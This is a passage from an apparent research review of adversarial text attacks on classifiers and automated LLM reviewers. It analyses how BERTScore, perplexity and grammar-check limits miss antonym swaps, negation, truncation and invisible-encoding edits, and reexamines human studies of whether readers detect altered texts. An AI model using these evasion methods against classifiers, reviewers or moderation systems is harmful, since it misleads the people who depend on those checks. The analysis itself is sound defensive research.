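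Some attacks also use a grammar checker as a limit. Chiang and Lee tested LanguageTool, an open-source checker, on 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a form that was certain to be wrong, and LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. It found no error in "IBM to hires even more new workers". An attack can therefore meet both a similarity limit and a grammar limit with a sentence whose error most native speakers would notice.

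### Harmful edits that pass: opposites and negation

Antonyms score like synonyms because BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. In "the soup was too ___", both "hot" and "cold" are good guesses. Words that often appear in the same contexts end up with similar vectors, even if they have opposite meanings. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) describes this as the main problem with metrics such as BERTScore.

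Context does little to separate the embeddings of "hot" and "cold", because the surrounding words are the same in both sentences. BERTScore then averages this one fairly good match with many nearly perfect ones.

Training on other data can reduce the problem. Some attacks use word vectors adjusted with lists of synonyms and antonyms, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee measured how well similarity between these vectors separated right-sense synonyms from other kinds of replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was 0.980 for antonyms but 0.627 for wrong-sense synonyms. For other forms of the same word it was 0.433, worse than chance, so raising the similarity threshold would remove more right-sense synonyms than wrong verb endings.

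Two sentence encoders trained on human ratings of sentence similarity also separated antonyms from synonyms better than the Universal Sentence Encoder, but they still failed to separate right word senses from wrong ones. A larger and more highly rated encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, did not help as a filter, so a generally better model isn't necessarily better at this task.

None of these results is for BERTScore. Most direct tests of it come from machine translation research, where a reversed meaning is also a serious error. In an example from the 2021 paper on the sentiment-aware measure, the reference translation expresses surprise at an amount of happiness, and the machine translation expresses surprise at the same amount of anger. The sentences otherwise mean the same, and their BERTScore is 0.85. That would just meet the 0.85 limit in the attacks on automated reviewers, although the score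 and the limit may be based on different embedding models.

*BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) tested this on a larger set of translations with errors in words that carry sentiment. BERTScore penalised these errors no more than errors in any other word, and did not adequately reflect a change to the exact opposite sentiment. Translations from Arabic or Spanish with critical sentiment errors scored only 8 points lower on average than those with none. BERTScore did give much lower scores to nonsense translations, so it can separate related text from unrelated text, but an attack limit has to pass a much harder test.

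*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) compares several similarity scores for two sentences with opposite meanings. One calls a project "a complete success, exceeding all expectations", and the other calls it "a complete failure, falling short of all expectations". BERTScore precision is 0.9733, recall 0.9556 and F1 0.9644. Universal Sentence Encoder similarity is 0.8191. OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked to rate similarity from 1 to 10, gave the pair a 1.

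How serious this is for BERTScore depends on the limit. If the researchers used the package's default model, 0.9644 corresponds to a rescaled score of about 0.79. The pair would easily pass a limit of 0.85 on the raw score but fail the same limit on the rescaled score. A strict limit can therefore exclude a reversal in a short sentence, but the same reversal in a long abstract would probably pass either way.

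Negation is even harder to detect because it may add only one short word. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which Ettinger (2020) had BERT complete statements about what category a thing belongs to. BERT produced the same kind of completion with and without "not", so it would complete both "a robin is a ..." and "a robin is not a ..." with "bird". Later researchers got correct completions after training the model further on negation.

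The same weakness appears in BERT-based metrics. Several groups, including Sai and colleagues (2021), ran BERTScore and other metrics on sentences with many kinds of deliberate errors. Scores stayed relatively high for negated sentences but fell for other errors.

This is unsurprising given the formula for BERTScore. Suppose an attack adds "not" to a 20-token sentence and every original token still has a perfect match, so recall stays at 1. If the best match for "not" scores about 0.83, as it would for a token in an unrelated sentence, precision falls to 0.992 and F1 to 0.996. Adding "really" in the same place would lower the scores by about the same amount. In practice, the new word would also change the vectors of nearby tokens, but the score would have to fall a long way to reach any limit in use.

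In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged good texts in 18 ways, including negation, and they do not list negation among BERTScore's blind spots. This does not contradict the evidence above, because a metric passed their test if its score fell by any amount as the damage increased. An attack limit depends on how far the score falls, so a drop from 1 to 0.996 would pass their test and still satisfy every similarity limit that attackers use.

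They also wrote a search program that changed words in translations while keeping BERTScore high. Some harmful edits raised the score slightly. Changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised it by 0.28%, and changing "He thinks" to "They thinks" raised it by 0.17%. The score could rise because each text in the dataset is compared with a second human translation. An attacker compares the altered text with its original, which already has the highest possible score, so even the best edit lowers the score slightly.

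When they turned these findings into general rules, such as always switching pronouns, and applied them to the whole dataset, the rules did not reliably make BERTScore fail. The failures are real but depend on the sentence, and an attack that tries many alternatives can search for the sentences where they occur. BERTScore's average performance is therefore a poor guide to how well a BERTScore limit will work.

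### Harmful edits that pass: nonsense and missing text

Perplexity fails in similar ways. He and colleagues collected the most frequent four-word sequences in a set of Wikipedia articles and strung them together at random into 256-token passages. The results read like "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". Real paragraphs from the same collection had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 25.6. Passages built from the 100 most frequent sequences had a perplexity of 18.2, and those built from the ten most frequent had a perplexity of 4.5.

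The probabilities for individual tokens show why. The model assigns a low probability to the start of each new sequence but a high probability to its last words. After "in the middle", for example, "of" is almost certain. Enough predictable words lower the perplexity even though the passage as a whole makes no sense.

Repetition has the same effect. He et al. took real paragraphs with an average perplexity of 21.8 and added copies of their last four tokens. Ten copies reduced the perplexity to 15.5, and thirty reduced it to 8.1. The paragraphs were about 250 tokens long, so adding only about 40 tokens cut the perplexity by 29%. However, a reader would notice such crude padding.

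The choice of scoring model can also favour the attacker. He et al. had GPT-2 models of different sizes write passages, then scored the passages with several models. The small GPT-2 gave its own text a perplexity of 21.1 and the large GPT-2's text 24.4. OPT-2.7b, a bigger model from another developer, reversed the ranking, giving the small model's text 24.2 and the large model's 17.2. A low perplexity may therefore mean only that the scoring model, or a related one, wrote the text. This is a reason for caution about attacks such as Kaneko's, whose pseudocode computes perplexity with the same model that writes the paraphrases.

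BERTScore did not always detect missing text in these tests. He et al. cut off the ends of news summaries and compared what was left with summaries that other people had written of the same articles. Recall fell as it should, but precision rose, because summaries of the same article tend to agree more at the beginning than at the end. The two changes cancelled out, so F1 did not fall. Every metric detected the cuts in a set of short translations that closely resembled their references.

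An attack is more like the translations, because the altered text closely resembles the original. Shortening the text would lower recall and leave precision near 1, so F1 would fall only slightly. Removing the last fifth would give an F1 of about 0.98 if the missing tokens matched the remaining text only as well as unrelated tokens do. The missing part could be the sentence that states a paper's main limitation.

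Recall also has the opposite weakness, since it does not penalise additions directly. When He and colleagues replaced each summary with the entire news article, BERTScore recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, while F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.065. Guo and colleagues used recall alone in their 2021 attack, which mattered little because the attack only swapped tokens. A recall limit would be a poor choice for an attack that can add whole claims.

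### Harmless edits that fail

The typo in "goodd" is a harmless edit with a bad score, and the same happens in full attacks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed Charmer, an attack that changes a few characters at a time, and compared it with attacks that replace whole words or tokens, including the 2021 attack by Guo and colleagues. The table shows the average number of characters each attack inserted, deleted or replaced, and the GPT-2 perplexity of the resulting texts, for short film reviews and longer news texts.

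| Attack | Characters changed, reviews | Perplexity, reviews | Characters changed, news | Perplexity, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 12.20 | 296 | 17.76 | 193 |
| BERT-Attack | 12.19 | 347 | 20.66 | 118 |
| TextGrad | 21.61 | 335 | 55.38 | 298 |
| TextFooler | 17.17 | 539 | 53.18 | 334 |
| Charmer | 1.47 | 569 | 3.68 | 161 |

On the reviews, Charmer made by far the smallest changes and had the highest perplexity of the five attacks. On the news texts, it had the second lowest perplexity, even though it changed more than twice as many characters. The length of the news texts probably explains much of this. The comparison is imperfect because success rates on the news texts ranged from 30% for BERT-Attack to 99% for Charmer, and some texts are easier to attack than others.

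The comparison shows that perplexity and the amount of change can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had an interest in this outcome, because perplexity makes their attack, Charmer, look bad on short texts. Changing few characters also does not prove that readers would miss the changes. Charmer often inserts stray punctuation, which may look stranger than an ordinary typo.

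BERTScore also gives low scores to some edits that keep the meaning. Zhang and colleagues looked through 560 pairs of machine translations and references for cases where its scores disagreed with human ratings. It handled synonyms and changes in word order well, but it scored one translation low partly because it did not match "5ft 11in" with "1.80 metres", which are the same height. They also report that it had difficulty with factual errors. Both problems arise because BERTScore matches tokens by their typical surroundings, so a wrong number looks much like the right one, while the same quantity in other units looks different.

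Sultana and colleagues give a longer example. The original is a spam message about important customer service news, with an instruction to call a number immediately. The rewritten version is a polite note about changes to a billing process, with a request to call the same number. BERTScore F1 is 0.8285, and similarity from the Universal Sentence Encoder is 0.2871. With the BERTScore package's default model, that F1 is slightly below the average for two unrelated sentences from the web. Both scores are much lower than those for the pair about success and failure.

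However, the rewritten message drops the company's name and invents a monthly subscription that began on February 1st. A person comparing the two messages might well say they mean different things, even though they serve the same fraud. Sultana and colleagues judge similarity by whether the message still achieves the attacker's aim, which is a looser standard than whether it keeps its meaning. One pair of each kind is also too few to show how often BERTScore ranks the pairs in the wrong order.

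They had a practical reason to look for another measure, because many of their own attack texts would fail a BERTScore limit of 0.85. Their attack uses language models to rewrite whole messages, and the average BERTScore F1 of the results was between 0.80 and 0.89, depending on the task and model. The language models they used as judges gave the same texts average ratings between 6.9 and 8.6 out of 10.

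Those ratings don't reliably show which rejections were mistakes. Sultana and colleagues found that the judges sometimes gave high scores to fake news with invented scenarios or to short fragments of the original message. Many of the rewritten insults had also lost much of their aggression. Some of the low BERTScores may therefore have been correct.

### Edits that only people or only machines can see

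Programs compute perplexity and BERTScore from character codes, while readers see shapes on a page or screen. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) reports that Boucher and colleagues, in *Bad Characters*, made classifiers fail by changing the encoding of sentences in ways no reader could see. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a message's layout and styling convey harmful content that people can read at once but moderation systems built on language models miss.

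## Experiments on whether readers notice the changes

Most attack papers that test altered texts on people use very few participants. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier papers and found that three had no human participants and eight used two to six. In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021), for example, five film fans scored 400 altered reviews from 1 (machine-generated) to 5 (human-written). The new attack's average score was between 3 ("not sure") and 4, and its designers concluded that it was the hardest to perceive of the attacks they compared. But the set contained no unaltered reviews, so there is no way to know how the same five people would have scored them.

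*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* reports an experiment in which paid workers judged both original and altered film reviews. They labelled the altered reviews only 2% less accurately, and there was a fairly small difference between the two sets in how likely they thought it was that a machine had replaced words.

The results of three larger studies seemed, at first sight, less favorable to attackers. All three studies used texts that had fooled a classifier while staying within the attack's own automatic limits.

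| | Morris and colleagues | Dyrmishi and colleagues | Tonni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested for suspicion | TextFooler | Nine word-substitution attacks | Three word-substitution attacks and one that makes typos |
| Texts | Film reviews of about 20 words | Film and service reviews of up to 50 words | Film reviews of about 21 words |
| Readers | Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 378 people from university networks, LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific | Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
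| Answers | Real or computer-altered | Human-written or computer-altered | Five-point scale |
| Altered share of the texts | 50% | 50% | 80% |

None of these attacks used BERTScore as a limit. The two later studies took their attacks from the TextAttack software library, whose documentation, *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use*, lists limits on sentence-embedding similarity, distance between word vectors, the share of words changed and, for a few attacks, a language model's score. The experiments therefore test whether limits of this general kind keep readers from noticing changes, and only partly test the pairing of perplexity with BERTScore.

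### How often readers suspect an altered text

Morris and colleagues showed workers 100 film reviews and TextFooler's altered version of each, in shuffled order, and collected ten judgements per text.

| | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Originals (1,000 judgements) | 814 | 186 |
| Altered texts (1,000 judgements) | 430 | 570 |

The main figure in their paper, 69.2%, is the judges' accuracy across original and altered texts combined. They were right 814 times about originals and 570 times about altered texts, out of 2,000. They flagged 57% of the altered texts. Later work has confused the two percentages, and Tonni and colleagues write that the judges "correctly nominated 69.2% as suspicious". The mistake is understandable, because the original table labels the accuracy row "Non-suspicion %".

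The number of judges who flagged a review varied a great deal from one review to another. TextFooler's changes left one review with the phrase "paper lean favours qualities", and seven of the ten judges flagged it. In another, it only changed "something really rather special" to "something really rather singular", and one judge in ten flagged the altered version, the same as for the original. Five judges in ten flagged an untouched review about a "formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue", and five flagged the altered version, which had "families tearjerker" and a "tremendous irish brogue".

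Dyrmishi and colleagues obtained similar rates with many more attacks. Their participants judged 60.33% of altered texts and 21.43% of originals to be computer-altered. The rate for altered texts ranged from 46.5% to 68.5% across the nine attacks, so even the lowest rate was more than twice the rate for originals.

Tonni and colleagues instead asked workers to rate text from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the worker was very confident that a human had written the text without computer alteration, 2 that a human probably had, 3 that the worker was uncertain, 4 that a computer had probably altered the text, and 5 that the worker was very confident a computer had altered it.

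| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 234 | 227 | 39 | 83 | 20 | 2.05 |
| Altered texts | 710 | 835 | 215 | 438 | 214 | 2.42 |

They report collecting 3,715 annotations, but these counts add up to 3,015, which is the number of texts (603 originals and four altered versions of each). The table therefore probably gives one score per text, even for the 315 texts that three workers rated.

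Most altered texts got a 1 or a 2. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, workers suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. The 27% is less than half the rate in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and Tonni and colleagues call it "ridiculously low". They also try counting every rating from 2 to 5, although a 2 meant "probably written by a human". On that count, workers suspected 71% of the altered texts, which seems to fit the earlier finding better, but they also suspected 61% of the originals.

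### Separating detection from general suspicion

A reader who calls every text altered will catch every attack without having noticed anything. The rate for altered texts therefore means little without the rate for originals. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, combines the two rates into one index:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $H$ is the share of altered texts that readers flag, and $F$ is the share of originals they flag. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about -1.

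The index is based on a model in which every text seems strange to a reader to some degree, and the reader flags it if the strangeness passes a personal threshold. The perceived strangeness of originals and of altered texts forms two overlapping bell curves, and $d'$ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. A more suspicious reader has a lower threshold, which raises both $H$ and $F$ but leaves $d'$ the same. If readers can't tell the two kinds of text apart, $d'$ is 0.

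None of the three papers reports $d'$. Applying the formula to their published counts and rates gives these values:

| Study | Altered texts flagged | Originals flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 57.0% | 18.6% | 1.07 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 60.3% | 21.4% | 1.05 |
| Tonni and colleagues, ratings of 4 and 5 | 27.0% | 17.1% | 0.34 |
| Tonni and colleagues, ratings of 2 to 5 | 70.6% | 61.2% | 0.26 |

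The first two studies give almost the same $d'$. The two ways of counting the five-point ratings also give roughly the same $d'$, about 0.3, although they seemed to give opposite results. The workers in the third study were much worse at telling altered texts from originals, and the 71% that seemed to match the earlier result has the lowest $d'$ in the table. If half the texts were altered, a reader with a neutral threshold would be right about 70% of the time with a $d'$ of 1.05 and about 56% with a $d'$ of 0.3.

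The index $d'$ is only approximate, because the two bell curves may not have the same width. In the five-point data, ratings vary more for altered texts than for originals. Ratings of 5 make up 8.9% of the ratings for altered texts and 3.3% for originals, and counting only these raises $d'$ to 0.49. This would be expected if a minority of the altered texts were obviously altered and most of the rest passed for ordinary reviews. Pooling answers from readers with different thresholds also tends to make $d'$ slightly too low.

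Another experiment by Tonni and colleagues shows that workers' ratings depend on how many altered texts they expect. Workers in the main study did not know that 80% of the texts were altered, and may have assumed an even split. In a smaller survey with 750 ratings, the researchers told workers that most of the texts were computer-altered. The mean rating rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered texts and from 2.05 to 2.42 for originals, so workers who expected alterations found genuine reviews as suspicious as other workers had found altered ones. When the researchers falsely told workers that altered texts were in the minority, ratings fell slightly.

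Tonni and colleagues conclude that the instruction did not matter much, since the ranking of the four attacks stayed the same. This conclusion is fair for rankings but does not hold for flag rates, which depend on what readers expect.

The rate at which readers flag original texts matters even more outside an experiment, where altered texts are presumably rare. If 100 out of 10,000 reviews on a website were altered, and readers flagged reviews at the rates Morris and colleagues found, they would flag 57 altered reviews and about 1,840 genuine ones. If a moderator then removed every flagged review, only 3% of those removed would be altered.

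### Why the studies disagree about the same attacks

The nine attacks in one study and the four in another are different sets, which might seem to explain the gap. But three attacks appear in both. One is a faster version of GeneticAttack, which breeds successive generations of altered texts and keeps the most promising ones. For each attack, $d'$ compares the flag rate for its texts with the rate for originals in the same study:

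| Attack | Morris and colleagues | Dyrmishi and colleagues | Tonni and colleagues, ratings of 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.07 | 1.08 | 0.15 |
| GeneticAttack, faster version | not tested | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| BAE | not tested | 0.81 | 0.57 |

TextFooler's texts were fairly easy to detect in two studies but almost undetectable in the third, where their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the originals. The type of text can't explain the difference, because Morris and colleagues took their reviews from the same collection as Tonni and colleagues. Both groups also attacked BERT classifiers and recruited workers on the same platform. Low pay probably doesn't explain it either, since the workers who detected less were paid more (13 cents per text, compared with 5).

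The selection of texts may explain part of the gap. Tonni and colleagues used each original together with altered versions from all four attacks, so their reviews were probably easy to attack. Such reviews need fewer changes, which leaves readers less to notice.

Dyrmishi and colleagues' selection, by contrast, favoured heavily altered texts. They grouped texts by the share of words changed, in steps of 5% up to 40%, and drew from every group. As a result, 63% of the judgements in the first part of their questionnaire concerned texts with more than a fifth of the words changed. Morris and colleagues report that TextFooler changes 18.9% of the words in a film review on average. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that suspicion grew with the share of words changed, but heavy alteration can't be the whole explanation, because readers of those more typical texts did just as well.

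The tasks also required different amounts of attention. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues judged only ten texts for suspicion, after considering the grammar and clarity of each one. They were also told at the start that the program replaces some words with others. Tonni and colleagues gave workers batches of 53 sentences, including three attention checks, and told them only that an algorithm had changed characters, words or other features of some texts. A tired worker looking for any kind of change may well miss a slightly wrong synonym, but this is a guess, because none of the studies varied these conditions one at a time. Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why BAE seemed more suspicious than TextFooler to their workers but less suspicious to the earlier participants.

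Their workers also disagreed with one another. For the 315 texts with three ratings, the researchers measured how far the ratings lay from the middle one on average. The result was 0.61, a little under halfway between perfect agreement (0) and maximal disagreement (1.33).

It is better to compare the figure with chance. If workers had picked their ratings at random, in the study's overall proportions, the figure would have been about 0.70, and about 25 of the 315 texts would have received three identical ratings. In the study, 43 did, so the workers agreed a little about what looked suspicious. Carelessness among paid workers probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because three of the researchers' colleagues, all native English speakers, rated 75 of the texts and disagreed slightly more, at 0.65.

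### Which attacks readers notice

The study by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers enough attacks to compare their designs. The table combines the study's results with TextAttack's description of each attack. "Adjusted word vectors" are word vectors modified with lists of synonyms and antonyms.

| Attack | Source of new words | Automatic limits | Judged altered | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
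| FGA (GeneticAttack, faster version) | Adjusted word vectors | Share of words changed, word-vector distance, perplexity | 46.5% | 84.2% |
| BAE | BERT | Sentence-embedding similarity | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| CLARE | RoBERTa | Sentence-embedding similarity | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| IGA | Adjusted word vectors | Share of words changed, word-vector distance | 59.1% | 87.5% |
| TextFooler | Adjusted word vectors | Word-vector distance, part of speech, sentence-embedding similarity | 61.5% | 85.9% |
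| BERT-Attack | BERT | Sentence-embedding similarity, share of words changed | 63.9% | 71.1% |
| Kuleshov | Adjusted word vectors | Sentence-embedding similarity, language-model probability | 63.9% | 86.8% |
| PWWS | WordNet | None listed | 65.5% | 74.8% |
| PSO | HowNet, another dictionary of word meanings | None listed | 68.5% | 63.5% |
| Originals | | | 21.4% | 88.8% |

The two attacks without listed limits aroused the most suspicion, and the one with a perplexity limit aroused the least. The most useful comparison is between FGA and IGA, which both use a genetic search, take their words from the same kind of vectors and change at most 20% of the words. Only FGA limits perplexity, and its texts aroused suspicion 12.6 percentage points less often. This is some evidence that a perplexity limit helps, but it comes from about 100 judgements of FGA and 88 of IGA, and the gap could be due to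 chance. Kuleshov's attack also limits how improbable the new text may be under a language model, and participants flagged 63.9% of its texts, although it could change twice as large a share of the words as FGA or IGA.

Even with the perplexity limit, participants flagged FGA's texts more than twice as often as the originals. A limit can considerably reduce readers' suspicion of altered texts but still leave most of the difference in suspicion between altered and original texts.

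In the texts they had already flagged, participants found 45.28% of the altered words when they marked the ones they suspected. When they knew how many words the attack had changed and had to pick that many in every text, they found 52.38%. Picking words at random would have found about 23%, an estimate based on the number of texts at each level of alteration.

A reader who finds only half the altered words can still tell that the text was changed, because one word that is clearly out of place is enough.

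### Whether the meaning survives

Morris and colleagues also asked workers how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and the researchers collected ten judgements for each pair. They had proposed an average of 4 as the standard for a successful attack, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler did better because it requires a minimum sentence-embedding similarity between the two texts, which GeneticAttack does not. GeneticAttack limits perplexity, which helps keep sentences fluent but does not ensure that they keep their meaning.

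The workers disagreed here too. On average, about five of the ten chose the most common answer for a pair. Morris and colleagues later used ratings like these to set stricter limits for a new version of TextFooler.

Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues also doubted that the attacks preserved meaning. On a four-point scale, they rated the preservation of meaning 2.11 on average, close to the second-lowest answer, "somehow". The attacks reduced validity less, because a review can lose much of its content and still be clearly favourable or unfavourable. Participants gave 71.86% of altered texts the label in the dataset, compared with 88.78% of originals.

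The attacks included in this average differ sharply. Four of the nine have validity rates between 84% and 88%, not significantly below the rate for originals, and they are the only four that take their replacement words from adjusted vectors. Chiang and Lee found that such vectors separate antonyms from synonyms almost perfectly, which would prevent the simplest way of reversing a text's meaning, swapping a word for its antonym. The attacks that use BERT or RoBERTa to find a word that fits the gap did worse. The rate for BAE and CLARE was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible labels.

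BAE and CLARE also had the second and third lowest rates of suspicion. Their new words probably fit the sentence, so readers see nothing odd, but those words often change the opinion it expresses. Many of these attacks would go unnoticed only because the text has become a normal review with a different opinion. A low suspicion rate is therefore evidence of a successful attack only if people still give the text its original label.

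### Unclear meaning and bad grammar

Of the qualities that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, clarity had the strongest link with suspicion. Participants rated the clarity of each text from 1 (not clear) to 4 (very clear):

| Clarity of the altered text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged computer-altered | 86.8% | 75.7% | 56.7% | 25.5% |

Participants rated altered texts 2.60 for clarity on average and originals 3.44. When they found an altered text very clear, they flagged it only slightly more often than they flagged originals in general. Attacks that keep a text easy to understand might therefore arouse much less suspicion. But the evidence is only a correlation, since the same person gave both answers about the same text within a few moments. A strange word could have both lowered the clarity rating and raised suspicion, and someone who already suspected a computer may have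 been less willing to call the text clear.

The results for grammar are harder to believe. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants were less likely to suspect a text if they saw grammar errors in it, and conclude that perceived grammar errors are irrelevant to whether a text seems natural. Dyrmishi's later blog post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, repeats the milder point that grammar errors matter less than unclear meaning.

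It is more likely that the answers were coded in reverse. The questionnaire asked, "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that the grammar was good. Participants flagged 44.6% of the altered texts for which they answered "yes" and 73.0% of those for which they answered "no". If these answers are taken literally, participants were more suspicious of texts with bad grammar, as one would expect. The paper's conclusion follows only if "yes" meant that the text contained errors.

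Two other odd results would also make sense if the "errors exist" figures were really the share of texts with good grammar. First, in the last part of the questionnaire, participants said whether the attack had added grammar errors. An attack that adds many errors should also produce many texts that contain errors, but the correlation between the two published rates across all nine attacks is -0.91. BERT-Attack has the highest rate of added errors (55.4%) and the lowest rate of existing errors (23.7%), while CLARE has the lowest rate of added errors (16.4%) and the highest rate of existing errors (53.8%). Second, participants seemed to report fewer grammar errors as the number of altered words grew, whereas the grammar checker LanguageTool found more.

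The figures alone are not enough to prove that the coding was reversed, particularly because the two questions were about different texts. Dyrmishi (2023) published the participants' answers in *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z*, so other researchers could check. Until someone does, the study is poor evidence that readers ignore bad grammar.

Its comparison between people and LanguageTool does not depend on the doubtful question. Participants who saw the original alongside the altered text reported added errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. The gap is more striking because LanguageTool's figure counts all errors, not just added ones, and so should be at least as high. Some participants may have called a badly chosen word a grammar error. LanguageTool also misses many real mistakes, as Chiang and Lee showed.

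Morris and colleagues found that LanguageTool still counted more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many of these errors were ones that people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts, "a" or "an" came before a plural word 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions, in phrases such as "a grates, lanky flick". Readers would probably find such phrases suspicious.

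### Short reviews and forewarned readers

All three studies used English reviews, and the suspicion tests used texts of at most a few dozen words. All three took film reviews from the same collection. These reviews are full of jokes and compressed phrases, and the collection's publishers had already converted them to lower case and separated the punctuation from the words. These oddities may be one reason readers flagged about a fifth of the originals. An odd synonym might be easier to spot in a news report or a business email, where readers expect plain and careful wording. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that more formal writing, such as journalism, would be especially interesting to test.

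A longer text has more places to hide a change, but fooling the classifier may also take more changes. In a test described in *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), evaluators knew that a scientific paper had been attacked and by which method, and had to highlight the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain the changes. Synonym substitutions were still difficult to spot, which suggests that the detection rates for twenty-word reviews may not apply to long documents.

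Participants in all three of the larger studies also knew that a computer had altered some of the texts. People who read a hotel review or an email usually get no such warning, and no researcher asks them to judge every sentence. They would probably flag fewer texts, both altered and unaltered, given how stated prevalence affected the ratings. They might also read less carefully, which would lower $d'$.

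Nearly all the evidence concerns attacks that swap words one at a time. The exception is the typo attack in the study by Tonni and colleagues. Its texts had a mean rating of 2.55, worse than TextFooler's 2.24 but slightly better than BAE's 2.68. Dyrmishi notes in the blog post that the 2023 study predates the surge in large language models, whose fluent text may seem far less suspicious. A rewritten paragraph has no single swapped word for a reader to find, so we can't assume that the rates for word swaps apply to attacks that rewrite whole passages.

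## How closely metric scores follow human suspicion

If a similarity limit keeps attacks from being noticed, altered texts with higher similarity scores should seem less suspicious to people. Tonni and colleagues tested this on the film reviews that workers had rated from 1 (human-written) to 5 (computer-altered). They used several automatic measures to score each altered review against its original, then correlated those scores with the workers' ratings.

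### The correlation with suspicion

Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, shows how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. A similarity score that predicted suspicion perfectly would have an $r$ of -1, because higher similarity would always go with lower suspicion. Tonni and colleagues report these values, where BLEURT and MeaningBERT are measures that their designers trained on human ratings of sentence pairs:

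| | Typo attack | GeneticAttack, faster version | TextFooler | BAE | $r$ with suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean suspicion rating | 2.55 | 2.23 | 2.24 | 2.68 | |
| BLEU | 0.869 | 0.752 | 0.827 | 0.838 | -0.057 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.984 | -0.094 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.983 | -0.106 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.985 | -0.074 |
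| MeaningBERT | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.877 | 0.875 | 0.023 |
| BLEURT | 0.126 | 0.489 | 0.448 | 0.159 | -0.138 |

The square of $r$ is the share of the variation in suspicion ratings that a linear relationship with the metric accounts for. BERTScore F1 accounts for 0.88% of the variation, and BLEURT, which has the strongest correlation in the table, accounts for 1.9%. A text whose BERTScore is one standard deviation lower than another's will on average be rated only about 0.12 points more suspicious on the five-point scale.

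With about 2,400 altered texts, an $r$ of -0.094 is unlikely to be pure chance. BERTScore is probably related to suspicion, but far too weakly to identify which texts readers will suspect.

The averages also allow a rough check of the 0.85 limit used in the attacks on automated reviewers. BERTScore cannot exceed 1, so with an average of 0.985, at most a tenth of the altered texts scored below 0.85. Workers gave 27% of the altered texts a 4 or a 5, so at least 17% of the texts would have met the limit and still aroused suspicion. The true figure is probably close to 27%.

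### Narrow range and noisy ratings

The correlations may understate how well BERTScore could work on other texts. The four attacks' average F1 scores all lie between 0.984 and 0.986. When one quantity barely varies, its correlation with anything else tends to be weak. Height, for example, says little about who scores most in a professional basketball league, because nearly all the players are tall. If the BERTScores had a standard deviation $u$ times as large, and suspicion followed the same straight line with the same scatter around it, the correlation would be

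$$r_{\text{wide}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}.$$

If the BERTScores were spread twice as widely, the correlation of -0.094 would become -0.19, and with five times the spread it would become -0.43. A BERTScore limit could therefore be good at rejecting badly damaged texts, which this dataset hardly contains. But BERTScore hardly helps to predict which texts readers will suspect within the dataset's narrow range, which is the range that matters to an attacker whose texts already pass the limit.

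A narrow range of scores can't explain every weak correlation. BLEURT's averages for the four attacks run from 0.126 to 0.489, and readers found the two attacks with low scores more suspicious. The correlation between average BLEURT and average suspicion is about $r = -0.95$, though four points are very few. For single texts it is only -0.138, because the choice of attack accounts for about 2% of the variation in suspicion among the altered texts. A measure that ranked the attacks perfectly but couldn't distinguish between texts from the same attack would reach a correlation of about 0.15 at most.

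The rows of the table may not all cover the same texts. BLEURT's four averages have a mean of 0.306, but its published overall average is 0.428, which makes sense only if Tonni and colleagues also counted the unaltered originals. The same is true of BLEU, while BERTScore's overall average matches the altered texts alone. Including the originals would tend to strengthen a correlation, since they have nearly perfect similarity scores and lower suspicion ratings. BLEURT's stronger correlation than BERTScore's may therefore partly reflect this difference in the texts counted.

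Noise in the ratings weakens all the correlations. Most texts had only one rating, and another worker might have given a different one. The standard formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}},$$

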